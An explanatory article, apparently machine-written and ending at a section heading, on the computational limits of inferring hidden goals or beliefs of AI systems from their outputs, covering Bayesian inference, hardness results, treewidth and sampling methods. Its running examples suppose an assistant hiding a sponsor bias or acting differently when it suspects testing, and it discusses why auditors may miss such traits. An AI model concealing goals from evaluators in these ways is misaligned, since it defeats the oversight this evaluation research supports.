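# Tractability of inferring hidden properties of AI systems from observed outputs

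## What does it mean to infer a hidden property of an AI system from its outputs?

Inferring a hidden property of an AI system means reasoning from its outputs back to whatever in the system produced them. Anyone with access to a system such as a chatbot or a software agent can record its text and actions, but the record often lacks what people most want to know: what the system is pursuing, what it takes to be true, and whether it would behave differently if nobody were checking. Developers and the outside evaluators who test models for them try to infer these properties before a model is released.

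Much of the interest comes from the worry that a system could act helpfully during tests and pursue something else once people rely on it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can tell this kind of strategic deception from a simpler trained reflex without making claims about the system's beliefs and goals. In their view, a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour, whether or not anything inside it looks like a stored sentence. Since this ties beliefs to the behaviour they predict, the standard tool for inferring them from observed behaviour is Bayes' rule.

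### Bayes' rule and the sponsor

A *latent variable* is a quantity that influences the observations but is not itself observed. Write z for the latent variable and x for the observations. The *prior*, P(z), is the probability of each value of z before anyone looks at x. The *likelihood*, P(x | z), is the probability of seeing x if z has a particular value. The *posterior*, P(z | x), is the probability of each value of z after taking x into account, and Bayes' rule gives it:

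P(z | x) = P(x | z) × P(z) / P(x)

The denominator P(x) is the *evidence*, or marginal likelihood: the total probability of the observations, summed over every value z could have. (In ordinary speech "evidence" means the observations themselves. Here it is a single number.)

Suppose a shopping assistant may have a hidden goal of favouring a sponsor. An observer with a prior of 1% that the goal exists asks the assistant 100 questions to which the sponsor's product is one of two reasonable answers. The assistant would name the sponsor 60% of the time if it had the goal and 50% of the time if it didn't. The observer counts 60 mentions in the 100 answers.

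Each mention is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable with the goal as without it, and each omission is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. Multiplying these factors over all 100 answers gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. The prior odds were 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 7.5 to 99, a probability of about 7%.

The probability is this low, even though the assistant behaved exactly as a sponsored one would, because the prior is 99 assistants without the goal for every one with it. An assistant without the goal reaches 60 or more mentions by luck in about 3% of such runs.

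Doubt shrinks quickly with more data. After 600 mentions in 1,000 answers, the likelihood ratio is the ratio for the first 100 raised to the tenth power, about 560 million, and the remaining doubt is roughly one in 5.6 million. At the same rate of mentions, it takes about 230 answers to reach even odds and about 460 to reach 99%. The prior matters a good deal early on, since starting from 10% instead of 1% would have led to 45% after the first 100 answers. By 1,000 answers it hardly matters, and even a prior of one in a million would lead to a probability above 99%.

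This result assumes that the only candidates are a fair assistant and a sponsored one with known rates, and that the hidden property stays fixed while the observer collects answers. The second assumption is not always safe with language models. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini, in the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, and suggest that the instructions had changed what the model believed about itself, so that it was not lying when it called itself Qwen. An observer who pools answers from differently worded conversations may be averaging over different values of z.

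### From two hypotheses to a trillion

The sponsor calculation was easy because z had two values, so the evidence, P(x), was a sum of two terms. Working with odds made even that sum unnecessary, because dividing one posterior by the other cancels P(x).

Now suppose the assistant has 40 interacting yes-or-no traits, such as whether it favours the sponsor, avoids brand names, flatters the user, or behaves more carefully when it suspects a test. A full hypothesis about the assistant specifies all 40 traits, so there are 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, about 1.1 trillion, and the evidence has one term for each. Working with odds no longer avoids the sum, because "the assistant favours the sponsor" now covers half of these hypotheses. The observer has to add up some 550 billion terms for the sponsor goal and another 550 billion against it.

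The full sum is hard to compute because the traits interact. If the sponsor goal shows only when the assistant does not suspect a test, and a habit of avoiding brand names can mask it, the observer cannot judge the sponsor trait without also considering the other two. If the traits were independent before any outputs were observed, and each affected its own separate kind of output, the sum would split into 40 sums of two terms each, or 80 terms in all.

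*Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) illustrates this well-known statistical problem with n measurements, each of which comes from one of K clusters whose centres are unknown. The paper rewrites the evidence as a sum over every way of assigning measurements to clusters. Each term is easy to compute, but there are Kⁿ of them, so two clusters and 40 measurements already produce about 1.1 trillion terms. The paper attributes the difficulty of inference in such models to the need for this sum.

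Computing a trillion terms is feasible. A machine that handles a billion terms a second would finish in about 18 minutes, but it would need 13 days with 50 traits and about 40 trillion years with 100.

### Three obstacles

The sponsor can stay hidden for three quite different reasons, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

**Outputs may not be enough to determine the hidden property.** Suppose the fair assistant is replaced by one that has no goal but also names the sponsor 60% of the time, because its training text happened to praise the sponsor a great deal. If the two assistants being compared have the same probability of giving each answer to every possible question, each answer multiplies the odds between them by 1, so even a million answers leave the observer with the prior. A hidden property is *identifiable* when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely,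 and here the goal is not identifiable from answers.

Smith and colleagues give an everyday example of the same problem. Someone arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. This person might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere. Many such beliefs predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which one the person holds. Smith and colleagues think the problem is worse for language models than for animals. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants (food, safety, a mate) and work out from its actions what it believes. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain. A separate mathematical theory deals with the ambiguity of goals.

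**The observer may have seen too few outputs.** Suppose the hidden goal raises the rate of mentions from 50% to only 51%, rather than to 60% as before. The goal is still identifiable, but the observer now needs about 23,000 answers to get from a prior of 1% to even odds, a hundred times as many as before. Behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million is even harder to detect, because 1,000 random prompts have only a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. This *sampling* problem is severe for real evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs. They also report that outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for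 general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

**Finding the answer may take too much computation.** This is a problem of *tractability*, as in the example of the 100 traits. The clearest example from outside AI is public-key encryption. Only one original text fits an encrypted message, so an eavesdropper who has the whole message has enough information to identify the text. The message is protected because working backwards takes too much computation. Collecting more data does not help with that, but a better algorithm would, and sometimes an approximate answer is good enough.

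### What the observer can see

Whether a property is identifiable depends on what kind of data the observer can get. These kinds of data can be ordered by how much access they require.

| Access | What the observer gets | What it adds in the sponsor case |
|---|---|---|
| Passive samples | Transcripts of conversations that other people started | A count of mentions, which may only reflect what users asked about |
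| Chosen queries | Answers to the observer's own questions | Controlled comparisons, such as a question where a rival's product is plainly better |
| Output probabilities | The probability the model gave to each possible next word | The 60% itself, from a single query, if the answer is one word long |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes internally while it answers | Possible traces of the sponsor that never reach the answer |
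| Weights | The stored numbers that fix the model's output probabilities for every input | In principle, its response to every question, including questions nobody has asked |

An observer who can only submit inputs and see outputs has *black-box access*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *White-box access* means the observer can also read the model's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also includes gradients, which measure how the output would shift if these values changed slightly. Charnock and colleagues add an intermediate "grey-box" level, which covers output probabilities, a limited view of the activations, and permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data.

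Black-box access takes many forms. A company can let evaluators query a version of the model without its safety training, or read the model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Companies also have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can let an outsider reconstruct details of a model's architecture.

More access can make a property identifiable but still hard to infer. The two assistants that both name the sponsor 60% of the time are indistinguishable by their answers, but their weights may well differ, so a property that was unidentifiable from outputs may be identifiable from the weights. The observer then has to find which of billions of numbers carry the difference and what the difference means, which could take a great deal of effort. Looking at the training text might settle the matter with less effort.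 This is an example of what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which covers the data, documentation and internal test results that surround a model.

### How computer scientists measure cost

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, if the time grows with the square of the number of traits, doubling the traits quadruples the time. The time needed to add up one term per setting grows much faster, because each additional trait doubles the work. We call a problem *intractable* here if nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

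Many problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check; MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as examples. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly NP. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

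A problem is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P") if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes a standard case with a row of on/off switches and a list of rules that each mention at most three switches. One can ask whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules, or how many settings do. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether any such setting exists. With 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ settings to try.

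The evidence in Bayes' rule is a weighted count of this kind. If all settings of the traits are equally probable beforehand, and each setting either always or never produces the observed outputs, then the evidence is the fraction of settings that produce them.

The theory behind these terms changed in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that count the good settings of the switches fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of switches, n. The improvement is slight. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new exponent still outgrows n raised to any fixed power below 1, which is far from polynomial time, and they still have to assume that P does not equal NP. Neither algorithm is of practical use. In *Lowered crossover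 points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) tightened the analysis of Anthropic's method and still estimated that, on general problems of this type, it overtakes the best older algorithms only when the number of switches exceeds about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion.

NP-hardness and #P-hardness are *worst-case* notions. If P does not equal NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but those instances may never arise in practice. *Average-case* hardness concerns instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Encryption depends on it, because a cipher that was hard to break only for a few keys would be useless. A proof that inferring hidden traits is NP-hard therefore rules out a fast method that works on every possible system, including systems built to defeat it, but does not show that the traits of any particular chatbot are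 hard to infer.

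## Which inference problems are computationally intractable?

Exact inference about hidden traits is intractable in general, and approximate inference mostly is too once there are observed outputs to account for. Whether a particular case is tractable depends largely on how the traits interact. Computer scientists have proved most of the known results for *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of variables with arrows running from causes to effects, where following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of a complete setting of the variables. In a network for the shopping assistant, the hidden traits would be at the top and the answers at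 the bottom.

### From a logic puzzle to a posterior

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Dan Roth proved in 1996 that it is #P-hard. Researchers usually prove such results by showing that a fast inference algorithm could also be used to solve logic puzzles fast. Park and Darwiche (2011) give a construction that does this in a few steps in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*.

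Take three on/off switches, A, B and C, and three rules: A or B is on; A is off or C is on; B is off or C is off. The network then looks like this:

1. Each switch becomes a variable with no parents, which is on with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
2. Each rule becomes an OR variable, whose parents are the switches in the rule. Its table contains only 0s and 1s: it is true if at least one of the rule's two conditions holds, and false otherwise.
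3. A final AND variable is true if all the rule variables are true, and false otherwise.

Each of the eight settings of the switches has probability 1/8. Two of them satisfy all three rules (A and C on with B off, or B on with A and C off), so the final variable is true with probability 2/8. With n switches, the probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ.

Computing this probability exactly therefore gives the number of solutions, so exact inference is #P-hard. Deciding only whether the probability is above zero determines whether a solution exists, which is already NP-hard when rules can mention three switches. The network also takes little computation to build, because a chain of two-input ANDs with small tables can replace an AND variable with m parents, which would need a table with 2ᵐ rows.

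The switches can also represent the traits of an AI system. Suppose an assistant has n hidden traits, each present with probability 1/2, and answers yes to each question in a list whenever at least one of that question's three conditions on the traits holds. An observer who gets a yes to every question has observed that the AND variable is true. The probability of this evidence is again the share of trait profiles that fit the answers. The posterior probability of the sponsor goal is the fraction of those fitting profiles that include it, so computing it means dividing one count by another.

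Finding one profile that fits can be much easier than this. The rules in the example mention only two switches each, and for rules that short, a fast algorithm finds a solution if one exists. Counting the solutions is still #P-hard. Brunner and colleagues translate any list of three-switch rules into two lists of two-switch rules, each about the same size as the original, whose solution counts differ by exactly the number of solutions of the original list. So an observer could have a profile that explains every output and still not know whether most of the other profiles that fit agree with it about the sponsor.

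### When an estimate is good enough

An auditor rarely needs a posterior to ten decimal places. Unfortunately, settling for an estimate helps only in some cases.

Estimating the probability of an event before conditioning on any observations is easy if an *additive* error of, say, one percentage point is acceptable. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) describes how to do this with *forward sampling*, which draws each variable at random from its table once its parents have values, then checks whether the event happened. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 runs are enough to put the estimate within one point of the truth with 95% confidence, whether there are 40 variables or 40,000.

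An estimate with one percentage point of additive error is useless if the true probability is one in a billion, and forward sampling would need about a billion runs to see such an event. *Relative* error is a better standard for rare events. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (Dagum and Horvitz, 2013) defines this standard as landing within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value with high probability. Meeting this standard is NP-hard, as the logic network shows. The probability of its final variable is zero if the rules have no solution and positive if they have one. Only zero is within a fixed factor of zero, so a fast algorithm that was right to within a factor of a million would still reveal whether a solution exists.

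Estimating a probability to within an additive error is also NP-hard once there are observations to condition on. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved this in 1993, and this result matters most for auditing because a posterior is a probability given some observations. Suppose we had a fast algorithm that estimates any posterior with an additive error below 1/2, which is barely better than no information. We could fix the final variable of the logic network to true and ask for the posterior probability that the first switch is on. If the estimate is above 1/2, the true value must be above 0, so at least one solution has the switch on, and we fix it on. Otherwise the true value must be below 1, so at least one solution has the switch off, and we fix it off. We then do the same for each remaining switch, keeping the earlier settings fixed. After n questions every switch has a setting, and together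 these settings satisfy the rules if any solution exists.

Forward sampling has the same difficulty, because the observer must discard every run that does not reproduce the observed outputs. If there are 100 outputs and each had an even chance of coming out differently, about one run in 10³⁰ reproduces them all. Better samplers exist, but none can be fast on every network unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

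These proofs use tables full of 0s and 1s, but real influences are usually less deterministic. Park and Darwiche cite a 1997 result, also by Dagum and Luby, that estimating probabilities becomes easy if the table entries are all above some fixed positive number and the number of observations stays below some fixed limit. Dagum and Horvitz use a finer measure, the *dependence value* of a network. For each variable, let l and u be the lowest and highest probabilities it can have as its unobserved parents vary, and let λ be the larger of u/l and (1 − l)/(1 − u). The dependence value D is the product of all the λ², and certain sampling algorithms run in time proportional to D⁴ times a polynomial in the number of variables. D is 1 if no variable influences another, but an OR variable with unobserved parents makes l equal to 0, and then the running time has no guarantee.

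Even weak influences make D⁴ large when there are many of them. With five variables whose probabilities can vary only between 50% and 60% depending on their parents, D⁴ is about 7,500. With 40 such variables it is about 10³¹, and adding up the trillion terms of the exact sum takes far less work. Dagum and Horvitz suggest choosing the few variables that contribute most to D, fixing them at each combination of values in turn, and combining the results. Each additional fixed variable doubles the number of cases, so this works if fixing a few variables removes most of the dependence.

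### The best explanation

An auditor may want to find the most probable combination of hidden traits, not just the probability of one trait. The simplest version of this problem assigns a value to every unobserved variable. Multiplying table entries is enough to check how probable a proposed assignment is, but finding the most probable assignment is NP-hard.

But a full explanation includes many variables that are of no interest. Park and Darwiche give the example of an engineer diagnosing a faulty device, who wants to know which components have failed but not what signals passed between them. Dropping the uninteresting variables from the best full explanation can give the wrong answer. Suppose there are ten ways in which an assistant with the sponsor goal could have produced the observed outputs, each with a posterior of 6%, and only one way for an assistant without the goal, with a posterior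 of 40%. The best full explanation has no sponsor goal, yet the goal has a probability of 60%. Choosing the most probable value of each trait separately can also fail, because those values may never occur together.

The engineer needs the best *partial* explanation, which is the set of values for the variables of interest that is most probable after summing over all the other variables. Park and Darwiche call this problem MAP, for maximum a posteriori. Scoring a single candidate is itself an inference problem, and there are exponentially many candidates. Park and Darwiche proved that MAP is complete for the class NP^PP, which means roughly that it is as hard as a search in which checking each candidate requires a weighted count. Computer scientists strongly suspect that this is harder than either searching or counting alone.

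The partial problem also stays hard in some networks where estimating an ordinary probability is easy. It remains NP^PP-complete when the network is only two layers deep, there are no observations, every variable is binary and every table entry is very close to 1/2. In general, even approximating the probability of the best partial explanation to within some fixed factor is NP-hard.

Asking about fewer variables helps. If their number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the network, one can list all their combinations and compute a probability for each, which is no harder in principle than ordinary inference. An auditor could use this method to check whether a model has one particular goal, but not to find the best joint profile of 40 traits, because there would be too many combinations to list.

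### Structures that make inference easy

Exact inference is nevertheless routine on many networks. The basic method is *variable elimination*, which removes the unobserved variables one at a time:

1. Pick a variable and collect every table that mentions it.
2. Multiply those tables together into one larger table.
3. Add up the entries over all values of the variable, which leaves a table that no longer mentions it, and put this table back with the others.

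When no variables are left, the product of the remaining numbers is the evidence. The method saves work because a table that does not include the current variable can stay outside the sum. For example, if 40 yes-or-no traits form a chain in which each trait depends only on the one before, no table ever covers more than two traits, so fewer than 200 multiplications replace the 1.1 trillion terms of the full sum.

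A *hidden Markov model* is a chain of this kind with outputs attached. The hidden state at each step depends only on the previous one, and each output depends only on the current state. Suppose that at each turn of a 100-turn conversation an assistant is in one of 50 internal modes, such as trusting the user or suspecting a test. There are 50¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of modes, or about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹, and the evidence is a sum over all of them. Variable elimination goes through the conversation turn by turn and keeps one running total for each mode, which is the joint probability of the outputs so far and the assistant now being in that mode. Updating one total takes 50 multiplications, one for each mode the assistant could have been in at the previous turn. Updating all 50 takes 2,500, so the whole conversation takes about 250,000 (plus a few thousand to account for the outputs), which a laptop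 can do in a fraction of a second.

The reduction in computation depends on having a single hidden state. If the assistant had five hidden features, each with 50 values and all influencing one another from turn to turn, the combined state would have about 312 million values, and the same procedure would need around 10¹⁹ multiplications.

The computation elimination needs generally depends on the largest table it creates, which depends on the order in which the variables are removed. An order has *width* w if its largest table covers w + 1 variables. With yes-or-no variables, that table has 2ʷ⁺¹ entries. The *treewidth* of a network is the smallest width that any order achieves. A network in which every variable has at most one parent has treewidth 1. A 10-by-10 grid in which each variable interacts only with its neighbours has treewidth 10, so elimination can sum over its 2¹⁰⁰ settings using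 tables of at most about 2,000 entries. But 40 traits that all interact directly with one another have treewidth 39, so elimination saves no computation.

*Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) concludes that the number of variables is not the limiting factor, and recommends checking the treewidth before turning to approximate methods. Finding the best order for eliminating variables is hard, but heuristics often find a good one. Memory can run out before time does. At eight bytes an entry, the largest table takes up about 17 gigabytes with treewidth 30 and about 17 terabytes with treewidth 40. Bodlaender and colleagues give theoretical reasons to think that no fast deterministic algorithm can avoid using so much memory.

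Observed outputs can make the treewidth much larger. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), measure treewidth after adding a link between every two parents of the same variable, because observing a shared effect makes its causes depend on each other. If either of two traits could explain an odd answer, learning that one is absent makes the other more probable. A single answer that depends on all 40 traits links every pair of them, even if the traits were originally independent. This is discouraging for anyone studying a language model, because its answers plausibly depend on many things at once.

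Where the treewidth is small, it makes all of the problems so far tractable except the partial explanation.

| Problem | Any network | Small treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Exact evidence or posterior | #P-hard | Polynomial time |
| Probability without observations, additive error | Polynomial time, by sampling | Polynomial time |
| Any probability, relative error | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Posterior, additive error | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
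| Best full explanation | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Best partial explanation | NP^PP-complete | Can still be NP-hard |

Finding the best partial explanation is the exception because summing and maximising do not commute. Elimination has to sum out all the variables outside the explanation before maximising over the others, which rules out most orders, often including all the efficient ones. Park and Darwiche proved that the problem is NP-complete even on polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables. Kwisthout (2015) describes a tractable case, in which the treewidth is small, each variable has few values, and the best explanation has a high probability.

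### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Kwisthout and colleagues also argued that fast inference requires small treewidth. Their theorem assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture about switches and rules that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. Under that assumption, no algorithm could handle arbitrary networks of unlimited treewidth in polynomial time. More exactly, for networks of treewidth t, the running time could not be the size of the network raised to a power that grows more slowly than t / log t. Dániel Marx had already shown such a bound for constraint problems, and the proof translated those problems into Bayesian networks of nearly the same treewidth.

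Because the hypothesis is false, this theorem and many other lower bounds that relied on it are now unsupported. The theorem's conclusion may still be true, but it needs a different argument.

The hardness results from earlier in this section still hold. Cooper's and Roth's proofs show that inference is at least as hard as deciding or counting, however long deciding or counting takes. The conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm exists depends on P ≠ NP, which remains unproven. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that P ≠ NP was missing, "surely not for lack of trying", from the hundreds of results that OpenAI had released earlier in October.

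Much of the case for treewidth also holds under other assumptions. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, proved that for every family of structures with growing treewidth, there are tables that make inference take more than polynomial time in the treewidth, even with yes-or-no variables. Roughly, any structure of high treewidth contains a large grid, on which one can lay out a hard problem. Their main assumption is a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP, which says that NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time even with a different algorithm for each input size. They also had to assume that the grid is large enough, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved. The result is weaker than the one by Kwisthout and colleagues, because it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows only a little faster than a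 polynomial.

Another possible basis is FPT ≠ W[1], a conjecture about finding k points that are all linked to one another in a graph of n points. Trying every group of k points takes about nᵏ steps, and the conjecture implies that the exponent of n must depend on k in any algorithm's running time. Bodlaender and colleagues show that this is the same problem as inference with few variables that have many values each. In the construction, each of k variables is a random point of the graph, and each pair of these variables has another variable that is true if the two points are linked. The probability that all the pairs are linked is above zero exactly when the graph contains such a group.

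Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses the same conjecture to recover several bounds that previously relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If it holds, no algorithm can colour a graph of treewidth t with three colours, so that linked points always differ, in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than t, with a technical condition on what counts as slower. Colouring is one of the constraint problems that Kwisthout and colleagues can translate into a Bayesian network, so a version of their conclusion probably holds under this weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues instead assume the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out reducing the exponent from n to n⁰·⁹⁹ or any other fixed power below 1. Many of the old bounds, including some that involve treewidth, then hold with a slightly smaller exponent.

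### What the new algorithms can compute

Both algorithms that refuted the hypothesis count solutions, which is the core of exact inference, so they might speed it up. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes OpenAI's algorithm as deterministic and exact, with memory use that grows only polynomially. Such limited memory growth would help when the tables produced by variable elimination are too large to fit in memory.

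The running time, however, is 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n). Suppose the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2. For a million switches, the exponent would fall from 1,000,000 to about 967,000, and older algorithms already do better than that. For 100 switches it would not fall at all. (The computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker bound, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, though it is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.)

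The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin calculated that, in the relatively easy case of counting with as many rules as switches, Anthropic's original algorithm overtakes the best older methods at 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules. A series of improvements lowered this to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's main algorithm amounts to exhaustive search until the number of switches passes 2 to the power of about 10.9 billion.

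Majdoddin's account of Anthropic's method also shows what it has in common with variable elimination. The algorithm first turns the counting problem into a network of K nodes in which every two nodes share a string of bits, so eliminating variables in any single order takes a lot of computation. It therefore rewrites the sum as a combination of many sums, some with minus signs, and gives each one its own order that takes little computation. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process.

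The gain at each stage is small. With four nodes and N possible strings between each pair, any single order takes at least N⁴ steps, and Majdoddin's version of the trick reduces this to about N³·⁹³. The gains have to compound across a huge network to beat the best older algorithms on general three-switch problems. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat them below roughly 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, whatever its constants, so a practical version would need a new idea.

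Even the theoretical gain can disappear when a problem is rewritten as a list of short rules. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses graph problems whose solution must be connected. The natural way to encode that condition takes about n log n switches for a graph of n points, so the new bound is no longer subexponential in n. Bayesian networks whose tables need many extra switches to encode could have the same problem.

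### What this means for one AI system

Hardness theorems apply to infinite families of problems, so they leave open how hard it is to infer the goals of a particular chatbot. For any single yes-or-no question about that chatbot, some fast program simply prints the correct answer, though nobody may know which program it is. Dagum and Horvitz accepted that they could not avoid the worst case but kept working on faster methods, arguing that many hard-looking problems contain removable complexity.

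Evidence from treewidth suggests that easy cases may be uncommon. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) found that in networks with random links, small treewidth disappears abruptly as links are added, while the networks are still quite sparse. However, AI systems are not random networks, and high treewidth does not prove that inference in a particular system is hard. The theorem by Chandrasekaran and colleagues only shows that some set of tables makes a given structure hard. The tables that describe a real system might make inference much easier, for instance if the outputs overwhelmingly favour one explanation. They might also make it harder than average, if someone designed the system to conceal a trait using cryptography.

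All these results also assume that the observer already has the network with every table filled in, which nobody has for a chatbot. Learning the network by questioning the system and reading it off the weights are separate problems with their own hardness results. In practice, the observer has to decide how detailed a network to use. Treating the assistant's traits as independent keeps the sum short, but the posterior will be wrong if a suspicion of being tested can switch off the sponsor goal.

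## What approximate inference methods are used, and what does each guarantee?

When exact inference takes too much computation, statisticians mostly use six families of methods: importance sampling, Markov chain Monte Carlo, sequential Monte Carlo, variational inference, loopy belief propagation and amortised inference. Because even approximating a posterior is NP-hard, none of them is likely to be both fast and accurate on every network. Some eventually reach the right answer but have no usable bound on how long that takes, while others finish quickly but have no bound on the error.

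All six methods rely on the joint probability P(x, z), which is the prior times the likelihood. It is usually easy to compute for any single hypothesis z, even when the evidence, its sum over all hypotheses, is not.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the sum from a random selection of its terms:

1. Draw hypotheses from a *proposal*, a distribution q that is easy to sample from, such as the prior.
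2. Give each one the weight P(x, z) / q(z), which corrects for how often the proposal produces it.
3. Average the weights to estimate the evidence. The share of the total weight that belongs to hypotheses with the sponsor goal estimates the posterior probability of that goal.

The evidence estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average, as long as the proposal can produce every hypothesis that might explain the outputs. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the posterior estimate is biased for any finite number of draws but approaches the true posterior as the number grows.

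An unbiased estimate can be badly wrong nearly every time. If the proposal produces the right explanation once in a billion draws, almost every run misses it and gives an estimate that is far too low, and a very rare run gives one that is far too high.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs about e^L draws, where L is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between posterior and proposal. L is the average of ln(posterior probability / proposal probability) over hypotheses drawn from the posterior. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

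The number of draws is exponential in L because the proposal rarely produces hypotheses typical of the posterior. A typical hypothesis from the posterior is about e^L times as probable under the posterior as under the proposal. Such hypotheses have nearly all of the posterior probability, so they have only about 1/e^L of the proposal probability, and finding one takes about e^L draws. This argument holds only if the logarithm of the probability ratio stays close to its average, L, which Chatterjee and Diaconis say is common in large systems.

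Suppose each of 40 independent traits has a posterior probability of 90%, but the proposal distribution gives each one 50%. Each trait adds 0.368 to the divergence, for a total of 14.7, so the method needs roughly 2.5 million draws, within a factor of about 100 in either direction. That is far fewer than the trillion hypotheses in a full list, but 100 such traits would take about 10¹⁶ draws.

It is also hard to tell when to stop sampling. A common check is to estimate the variance of the result from the same draws and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance there is a number of draws, the same for every problem, at which this check will very probably pass. Hard problems can need more draws than that, so passing the check doesn't guarantee an accurate result. The number in the theorem is astronomically large, but the check was also misleading in a small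 example with a known answer.

They suggest checking instead that the largest weight is a small share of the total. This works better, but no check that uses only the draws can detect a hypothesis that never appears among them. If one hypothesis has half of the posterior and the proposal produces it once in a million draws, the first thousand draws will almost certainly miss it, and their weights may all be equal, which would pass the check.

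*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a later analysis of the theorem, shows that the variance can be infinite while the divergence, and therefore the required number of draws, stays finite. It also finds that the theorem's main error term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving that term takes 16 times as many draws.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from one hypothesis and moves to others in small random steps. In the long run it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. The standard version, Metropolis–Hastings, repeats three steps:

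1. Propose a change to the current hypothesis, such as switching one trait on or off.
2. Divide the joint probability of the new hypothesis by that of the old one. The evidence cancels, so nobody has to compute it. (If some moves are more likely than their reverses, the ratio needs a correction.)
3. Move if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.

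Markov chain Monte Carlo converges to the posterior under mild conditions, mainly that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. But the *mixing time*, the number of steps it takes to get close, can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The usual cause is a posterior with several *modes*, which are clusters of probable hypotheses separated by improbable ones.

For example, suppose two profiles of an assistant's 40 traits explain its answers. The first lacks the sponsor goal and has a posterior probability of 25%; the second has the goal and a posterior probability of nearly 75%. They differ in two traits. Changing only one of these gives a profile a million times less probable than the first, and all other profiles contradict the answers. A chain that starts at the first profile and proposes one random change at a time crosses to the second about once in 40 million steps.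 A run of a million steps therefore has a 97.5% chance of never reaching the second profile. If it never does, its samples will look settled, but it will estimate the probability of the sponsor goal as 0% instead of 75%. Running more chains helps only if one starts near the second profile.

In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026), Sana, Wolf and colleagues observed similar traps in text. They repeatedly blanked out one random token (a word or part of a word) in a passage and had a model such as Google's BERT fill it in. The resulting chains of passages stayed among similar sentences for hundreds or thousands of steps at a time. One trap was the set of 100-token passages with at least 90 exclamation marks, where chains at the edge tended to drift further in. They also proved that, under certain conditions, escape becomes exponentially slow as the model's choices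 become less random.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

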